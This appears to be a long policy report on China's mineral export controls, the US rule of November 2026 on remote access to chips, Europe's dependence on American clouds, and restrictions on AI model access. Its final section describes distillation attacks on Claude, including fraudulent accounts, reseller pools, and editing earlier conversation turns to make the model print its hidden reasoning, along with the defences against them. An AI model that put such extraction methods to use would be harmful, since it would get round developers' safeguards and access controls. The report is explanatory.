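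The next controls were much harder to avoid because they applied to almost every country. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Exports nearly stopped, and some carmakers had to halt production. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, says Beijing was also responding to American pressure for tighter restrictions on ASML's exports.

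In October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad. An EU company shipping a component to Ukraine would have needed a Chinese licence if the component contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. The rules also covered goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, and closely resembled the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, which Beijing had long condemned.

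Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year. In exchange, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese companies, according to FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025). The White House said China would also end its investigations of American chip companies.

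The White House also claimed that China had agreed to effectively remove all the mineral controls it had imposed since 2023. China never announced this. It kept the April controls and began to issue general licences for repeated shipments, but only to selected exporters. Washington dropped the claim after Trump and Xi met again in May 2026. In *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence interprets this as implicit acceptance of the licensing system.

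The truce didn't stop smaller acts of retaliation either. In June 2026, China imposed export controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, in response to a Pentagon blacklist (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*).

### November 2026 and the January deadlines

On 9 November 2026, China extended its pause on the October 2025 rules by two months. A week later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists" (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and objected to its reach into other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

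On 24 November, China extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban, three days before the pause was due to end. It could have retaliated simply by letting the pause expire.

The controls now have different end dates:

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
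| Ban on exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

If China lets the pause end on 10 January, its claim over foreign-made goods can take effect, along with the controls on some industrial diamonds and battery technology that it announced in the same month as that claim. The truce's tariff relief expires on the same day. The April 2025 licences don't depend on either deadline.

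The Straits Times gives several reasons for Beijing's restraint. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a party congress in 2027, and Chinese officials are waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the new rule. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that China was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

### What China gained and what it cost

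China made substantial gains in 2025. Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, writes that China's mineral controls made Washington soften restrictions on chip-design software, jet engines and certain AI chips. In the truce, Washington also suspended the subsidiary rule, which would have extended American controls to many more Chinese companies.

The controls have mainly hurt China's reputation and its future market. Caixin's *Beijing’s Rare Earth Controls Risk Undermining China as a Reliable Supplier* (2026) reports that the EU Chamber of Commerce in China warned in April 2026 that the rare-earth controls were damaging the country's standing as a reliable supplier. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion in public finance for critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but they have paid out much less than they promised.

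Beijing seems to understand this risk. Teer argues that China avoided cutting off supply completely because that would have pushed its customers into an all-out search for other sources. It let exports of most materials rise again in late 2025 but kept them below normal.

### How fast the dependence is falling

Stockpiles could help soonest. American gallium consumers held about 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025 and use 19 tonnes a year, so their stocks would last roughly two months. Larger reserves would be cheap because the quantities are small. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. But stockpiles eventually run out, so consumers would still need to find another source.

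Recycling will add little to the supply of gallium and rare earths for years. Nobody in the United States recovers gallium from discarded products, although a plant in New York reprocesses factory scrap. Worldwide, recyclers collect less than 5 per cent of discarded rare-earth magnets.

New refining is more promising, at least for rare earths. American production of rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to about 8,900 tonnes in 2025, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). But imports rose from 53 to 67 per cent of American consumption in 2025 because consumption tripled. The main American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, produces mostly light rare earths, while most of the elements on China's April list are heavy.

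Outside China, rare earth refining and magnet making are further behind than mining. By 2035, existing and planned refineries outside China could process about two-thirds of the rare earths that mines outside China are likely to produce, but planned magnet factories could use only a third. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The US government has awarded $29.9 million for a gallium demonstration plant in Louisiana, but the plant is a long way from commercial production.

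Refineries outside the leading producers cost from 20 to more than 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run. Judging by the cost-share formula, chipmakers could afford this. But a single buyer has little reason to pay extra while Chinese gallium is available, and investors know that China can lower its prices. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) warns that even a relaxation of Chinese controls could threaten billions of dollars of US government investment in rare-earth projects. Guaranteed purchases or minimum prices would reduce that risk.

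### Whether China has a veto over American chip policy

The events of 2025 are the main evidence for calling this a veto. China restricted rare earths, factories began to stop, and within months Washington made concessions on several technology controls. China also meets Dylan's conditions for leverage, set out in the Dutch case, much better than the Netherlands does. The United States can't quickly replace Chinese refining, and China is large enough to endure a long dispute.

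But Washington gave up less than this suggests. CSIS's *London Calling* points out that the most consequential chip controls stayed in place. It also says that some of the controls the Trump administration traded away seemed designed to be temporary. If Washington imposed them partly to bargain with, removing them is weak evidence of Chinese power. Trump favoured selling some chips to China anyway, so minerals may have been only one reason for the reversal on Nvidia's H20.

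The November 2026 rule is the best evidence that China does not have a veto. The United States issued it during the truce, as two Chinese deadlines approached, and China responded by extending a concession. Chinese companies still need some American chips, so China has its own reason to avoid a wider fight.

China can clearly make new American restrictions more damaging to the United States, and it can persuade a president who wants a trade deal to delay or soften them. It has not shown that it can block a restriction that Washington is determined to keep. That assessment could change if the United States stops enforcing the November rule in exchange for another extension in January.

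## Cloud computing: the American rule on remote access and Europe's dependence

A company can use a chip remotely without owning it. Chinese developers have rented Nvidia accelerators in Southeast Asia this way, and American law generally allowed it until November 2026. A new rule now gives the American government some control over who may use American chips in other countries. European governments worry about their own reliance on American cloud companies. In 2025, an official in The Hague lost his Microsoft email because of American sanctions.

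### Why renting stayed legal

A cloud customer uploads code and data, the data centre's chips do the calculation, and the results come back over the network. Training can be done remotely because a run takes weeks, and a few extra milliseconds of delay between the customer and the chips hardly matters. Customers can also carry large datasets to the data centre on hard drives. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers.

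Export controls apply only when someone sends something abroad, and renting a chip doesn't move it. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued an opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Both opinions came years before anyone restricted AI chips.

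Owning chips abroad was harder for Chinese companies, because the 2023 rules also covered their foreign sites. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it kept a presumption of refusal for sales to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese company. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

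### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions based on how far the US government trusted the destination.

The first tier was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which could buy advanced chips almost freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes formed the last tier and could buy almost none. The more than 120 countries in the middle tier each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

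Some purchases didn't count towards the cap. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, an exception for small orders let a single customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. That is about 1,700 H100s. Data centre operators could also apply for approval. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that "universal" operators, from the United States and certain partner countries, could build around the world under one authorisation, and "national" operators could build in specified places. Universal operators had to keep at least three-quarters of their computing power in first-tier countries.

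This was an attempt to set terms for everyone, including many allies. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier. Poland and Portugal were in the second, along with Switzerland and Israel. Two European commissioners objected that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't count on American ones. His argument was weak in the short run, since Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for China, but stronger over a decade, because a government that expects rationing has reason to support any alternative.

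In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The announcement led some exporters to conclude that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries no longer needed licences. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that the licence requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. The bureau's guidance let legitimate data centres keep using chips they already had.

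### The rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Because it is an interim final rule, the Commerce Department could put it into force first and take comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. The department said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a case (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

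The first part concerns who uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so it may still allow some rentals.

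"Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The H200 has the same TPP and therefore the same limit, which is 95 standard servers of eight chips. Those servers need about a megawatt of power. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

A developer could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 with 758 chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so the same run would take about five months on 758 of them. If each of the 300 servers in the suitcase story held eight H100s, the total would have been about three times the limit.

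An operator can't get around the threshold by spreading chips over several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together "linked" data centres, whose networks let them pool resources, balance work and copy data as one system. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. That would be fairly convenient for running models, because the work divides easily, but much less so for training one large model.

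The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence. The usual de minimis allowance does not remove this requirement, because the rule still covers an American chip inside a foreign-made server.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The US government may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no American business, but it can much more easily stop that company from buying more Nvidia chips, which would probably hurt the company more.

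The second part now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. According to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt, subject to monthly reports, the first of which covered a cycle beginning on 1 December.

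Microsoft can therefore bring accelerators to Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Gayed, who favours deregulation, welcomes this as an advantage for American companies. The difference in treatment is also likely to increase their share of the cloud market in those countries, whether or not that was the purpose.

The rule finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. After the Sophgo affair, the department had introduced a presumption that advanced processors are restricted AI chips. The new rule gave chip designers in the newly restricted countries fewer ways to show a foundry that their processors are not.

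### How a data centre is meant to know its customer

Data centres, chip exporters and foundries must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and on anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly likely counts as knowing it, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

The Speedmatrix case shows why this may be difficult. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, owned the data centre, Speedmatrix operated the chips, and Alibaba reportedly used them. A server maker might know about YTL and Speedmatrix but not Alibaba. Ownership can also change quickly on paper, as Megaspeed's did three weeks after the 2023 rules. A test based on headquarters gives Chinese founders a reason to move theirs, or to rent through a Singaporean company with no visible connection to them.

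Few customers want hundreds of accelerators for months, and those who do sign large contracts. A cloud operator can see who pays and whose engineers need help when a run fails. It can often find out who the real user is if the penalty for not knowing is serious enough.

For some customers, the operator has to know what the chips are used for, as well as the customer's name and ownership. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media user sees next. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, builds recommender systems and large language models, and the same accelerators can train both. The operator would therefore have to inspect ByteDance's workload or trust the company's description of it.

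The rule leaves a larger gap in the United States itself. It controls exports, re-exports and changes of use in foreign countries, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in an American data centre, though the US government can at least inspect the data centre and question its owner directly. The rule also doesn't restrict Chinese customers who pay to use someone else's finished model, because they aren't renting chips to train their own.

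### The first weeks

The immediate effects appeared in Malaysia's financial markets. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that builds data-centre infrastructure, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders began to reassess projects that depended on Chinese demand.

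Some of the damage came before Washington released the rule. Three days earlier, on 13 November, bankers were already saying that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls were enough to worry lenders.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week later, the government advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)).

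Malaysia had good reason to cooperate. Data centres and cloud services made up nearly 44 per cent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, and they need American chips. The bureau had also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. By Dylan's conditions from the Dutch case, Malaysia has much less leverage than the Netherlands, because it controls nothing that the United States would struggle to replace.

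A separate American plan makes it harder to isolate the rule's effect. In November, President Trump announced plans to restrict American companies from building data centres overseas, but left the details for later. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that the restrictions could affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). The firm thinks American companies are unlikely to withdraw completely, because many customers need computing nearby and electricity is scarce in the United States too.

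None of these figures measures how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. Existing rentals could continue until February, so share prices and stalled loans mostly reflect what investors expected. The number of licences the bureau grants by then will be a better guide to the loss. If it refuses nearly all applications, Chinese developers will lose a source that the IFP had expected to provide almost a third of their advanced compute by the end of 2027.

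### The Remote Access Security Act

An administration can withdraw a rule as easily as it issued one, as happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, wants to put the power to control remote access into the export-control statute itself. The House passed a version of his Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it died in the Senate. Lawler introduced it again in 2025. By November 2026 the House had passed that bill too, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but the Senate had not.

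The November rule requires a licence only if someone sends the chips abroad or changes their use there. The act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network, wherever the chip is, so it could cover rentals inside the United States. It would also settle whether the department can regulate a cloud service at all, a legal question that remained after the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

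That question may soon matter in court. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals "contestable", and a data centre operator that relied on the old opinions would have a strong incentive to contest them. But the act would only grant a power to restrict rentals. It wouldn't set a threshold or require any president to use the power, so a president who wanted a trade deal with Beijing could leave it unused.

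### Europe's American clouds

European customers depend on American companies even for ordinary computing. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud market, estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 per cent of the European market for cloud infrastructure. European companies had 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017. Their sales roughly tripled over that period, but the market grew about sixfold. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, had about 2 per cent each.

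Europe's dependence on American cloud companies is only partly a chokepoint. A business that needs ordinary servers can rent them from OVHcloud in France or Hetzner in Germany. It is much harder to move software that depends on one company's own databases and security tools, or to find a European supplier with tens of thousands of linked accelerators. The EU's Data Act should make moving software easier, since it requires cloud companies to help customers leave and bans switching charges from January 2027.

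The US government has both of the powers over networks that Farrell and Newman describe. American law can require a cloud company to hand over data it controls, even when the servers are in Europe. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but that this had never happened.

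The other power is to cut someone off, and Europeans had recently seen an example.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025, Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official listed. Such sanctions bar American companies from providing services to a listed person without the US government's permission, wherever the servers are.

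The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians took this as proof that Washington could cut off a public institution's digital services.

Microsoft disputes that reading. It said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection", and that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. It also told the New York Times that it decided on the suspension in consultation with the court and did not suspend the accounts of four judges whom the United States sanctioned that June.

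These versions of events are mostly compatible. Khan lost his account, and the court kept its services. It remains unclear how much choice the court had, and why the judges fared better than the prosecutor under the same kind of sanctions. Microsoft said it had changed its policies in the meantime, which suggests that companies have some discretion in how they apply sanctions, but relying on that discretion would be risky.

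The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. A substitute existed for email and documents, and one official's lost account was evidently enough to make the court look for it.

Reuters reported in September 2025 that Washington was considering sanctions on the whole court, which would have been a much harder test. That April, Microsoft had promised to sue to block any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if the suit failed. A lawsuit might delay such an order, but no company can guarantee that it will win. The backup would be more useful if the partners had practised running Microsoft's cloud without its help.

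### What Europe plans to build

The European Commission's main answer for AI is the "gigafactory", a very large data centre that European companies and researchers can use. In February 2025, it proposed a €20 billion fund for four of them, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. In November 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe now planned seven for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more.

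If each site still has 100,000 chips, the seven sites will need 700,000, which is about six weeks of Nvidia's output in 2026. With B200s, they would together have the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s by itself. Newer chips would give the European sites more computing power, but American companies will be buying those chips too.

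The gigafactories' budget is also modest beside what American companies spend in Europe. Synergy estimated that these companies invested around €10 billion a quarter there in 2025, a rate that would match the whole budget in nine months. Seven gigafactories could give European developers a place to train large models, but they wouldn't replace the American clouds that European hospitals, banks and ministries use to run their ordinary software.

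### American chips in European data centres

Almost all of the chips in these data centres would come from Nvidia or another American designer. An early example is Deutsche Telekom's €1 billion AI data centre in Munich, announced with Nvidia in November 2025 and planned to hold up to 10,000 Nvidia chips. Whether such a site makes Europe less reliant on the United States depends on what Washington might try to do.

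| American action | Data centre run by an American company | European-run data centre with American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Order the operator to drop a customer | Takes effect at once | No direct authority, though the operator may comply to protect its American business |
| Demand a customer's data | The operator must normally comply | Harder, unless the operator has a presence in the United States |
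| Stop sales of new chips | Expansion stops | Expansion stops |
| Restrict which foreign customers may rent | Applies | Applies |

European ownership makes the most difference in the first two rows. In a case like Khan's, the operator would answer to a European court and could keep the service running. Chips already installed would also keep working if Washington stopped selling new ones. Spare parts and software updates would become a problem over time, but cloud companies expect a server to last five or six years, so Europe would have years to respond instead of hours.

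In the last two rows, European ownership changes very little. The AI Diffusion Rule shows how an export limit could affect the EU. Under its caps, one gigafactory in Poland would have exceeded the country's three-year allowance unless its operator had obtained special approval from Washington. The Trump administration abandoned the rule, but a later rule could bring the caps back.

The November 2026 rule already limits European operators, because it applies to American chips in Munich as it does to those in Johor. If all 10,000 chips in Deutsche Telekom's data centre were B200s, the company could rent only about 3 per cent of them to Chinese customers without an American licence. Few European governments will mind that restriction, but they might mind more if a future rule targeted a customer they wanted to keep.

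A European data centre full of American chips protects its users from a sudden cut-off and makes their data harder for the US government to obtain. But Europe still depends on American export policy, because the operator must buy the next generation of chips from Nvidia. To change that, Europe would need a competitive accelerator from outside the United States, and the €30 billion for gigafactories would mostly pay for more Nvidia chips.

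## Models: restricted access, copied outputs and open weights

Developers supply AI models in two ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Other developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own chips.

A developer can cut off a customer of a hosted model within hours. Even the US Defense Department has had a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's Claude models.

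A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison noted the same day that seven companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter. Those companies could continue to run the model and sell access to it even if Moonshot closed.

Open weights can still come with conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to AI models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot could sue a company that ignored this, but the company's copy would keep working. A developer can also stop releasing the weights of new models, though users can keep the ones they already have. Alibaba kept its Qwen 3.7 Max model closed in May 2026, then decided in July to release the weights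 of its successor.

### How developers restrict access

American law doesn't stop a Chinese customer from paying to use a finished American model, so American AI companies set their own rules. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A more explicit policy, which Anthropic called a clarification, took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the ban covers any organisation headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region, and any organisation controlled or majority-owned by people or companies there.

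Anthropic's restriction on Claude is broader than the US government's rule on remote access to chips, which depends only on where a company is headquartered. A Singapore company owned mostly by Chinese individuals could rent Nvidia chips under that rule without a special licence, but it couldn't use Claude.

Since 20 November, intermediaries that connect users directly to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval. They must also meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. People usually get around a ban through intermediaries. Willison describes a market, mostly in China, in which resellers pool accounts obtained through free trials or stolen credit cards and sell access at a discount.

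Developers also restrict access to some of their strongest models. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. Restricting access this way is the most reliable restriction because there are few accounts to misuse, but the developer gives up most of the revenue the model could earn.

Finally, developers limit what customers may do with a model's answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using outputs to train outside models but have not banned all such training. The main target is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

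### How distillation works

To copy an ability, such as writing code, from one model (the teacher) to another (the student), a developer prepares many thousands of prompts that require that ability. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce the same answers.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving each possible next token a probability. For an answer of n tokens, the developer measures the student's error as

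error = −(1/n) × Σ log P(next token in the teacher's answer)

where P is the probability the student gave that token, based on the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9, it adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error over millions of tokens.

The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, and the developer then trains the student towards the answers with high grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

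Developers often use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In its 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without R1's answers. A fairly small number of good examples can therefore transfer a lot of reasoning ability.

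The student learns only from the teacher's answers to the prompts its developer thought to send, without access to the teacher's weights. The developer still has to train a capable base model first and find chips to run the result. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over, because a student can learn to write exploits from Claude's answers without learning when Claude would refuse.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. Recent models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually hide these steps or show only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports on Anthropic's test of how much this matters. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Without a score for the same student before distillation, the test can't show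 how much distillation helped overall.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Google and OpenAI have made similar complaints about their own models, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The table gives the numbers Anthropic published for four of the companies, where an exchange is one request and its answer.

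| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic reported them | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | September 2026 | Reasoning |

The Alibaba exchanges took place between May and July 2026 and reached nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters report. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

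Some of the later methods were harder to spot because they used real conversations. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its responses, some of which included sensitive information from individuals and large companies. It also says that Chinese developers bought records of other people's conversations from resellers, who had saved them without permission.

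Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells competing models and supports export controls. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records. The Reuters report on the September accusations includes no reply from any of the accused companies.

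People also dispute whether they did anything wrong. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison quotes, says developers are hypocritical when they train on other people's unlicensed work and then forbid others to train on theirs. Thompson wants an American law that treats collecting training data as fair use and bans terms that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. He also thinks stopping distillation is nearly impossible, since it is "literally just querying the API".

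### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models and is therefore poor evidence against export controls. The number of exchanges isn't enough to tell whether this is right. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, while Alibaba's 151 million are almost 190 times the number of R1 examples. If the figure for Alibaba is right, the company had easily enough to improve a model substantially, but how much the material helped depends on the quality of the answers and on what Alibaba's own model could already do.

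Training compute is a less direct clue to distillation. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the computation, yet it scored nearly as well on Epoch AI's index of capabilities (148 against 150). Distillation could explain some of the difference, but so could better training methods. Epoch AI also labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

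Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, is evidence that Chinese developers do more than copy. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A model trained on the outputs of several others could combine their strengths, but one that beats most of the models it likely learned from probably owes a lot to its developer's own work.

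Stronger defences may provide a better test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that attempts to extract its models' reasoning in internal tests succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

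If distillation mattered a great deal, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. But this effect will be hard to isolate because the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in the same few weeks. EconoTimes reports that the limits on compute may delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from November until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's major models from about six months to a year or more.

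### What the defences cost

One extraction method exploited the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic's servers return to customers, who send it back with the next request so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers found they could get Claude to print this reasoning in plain text by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the servers now check that the earlier messages are unchanged. On most recent models, the check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone.

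Legitimate developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, and some have had to rewrite their software. Anthropic's other measures include a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It reportedly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand by mistake. Anthropic charges for all blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. The company has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

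Distillers pay for their requests, so a developer that blocks them loses revenue. Anthropic says it turned away paid requests amounting to trillions of tokens. It also warns that distillers can switch to a less protected model. A developer can protect its own models' reasoning, but its rivals' models may be nearly as useful to copy.

### The American control on model weights

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but a thief or a careless employee could pass on the weights themselves. The US government also briefly tried to regulate where developers could send weights. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. American developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. Published weights were exempt.

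The control never took practical effect. The Commerce Department did not enforce it or the rest of the rule, and formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

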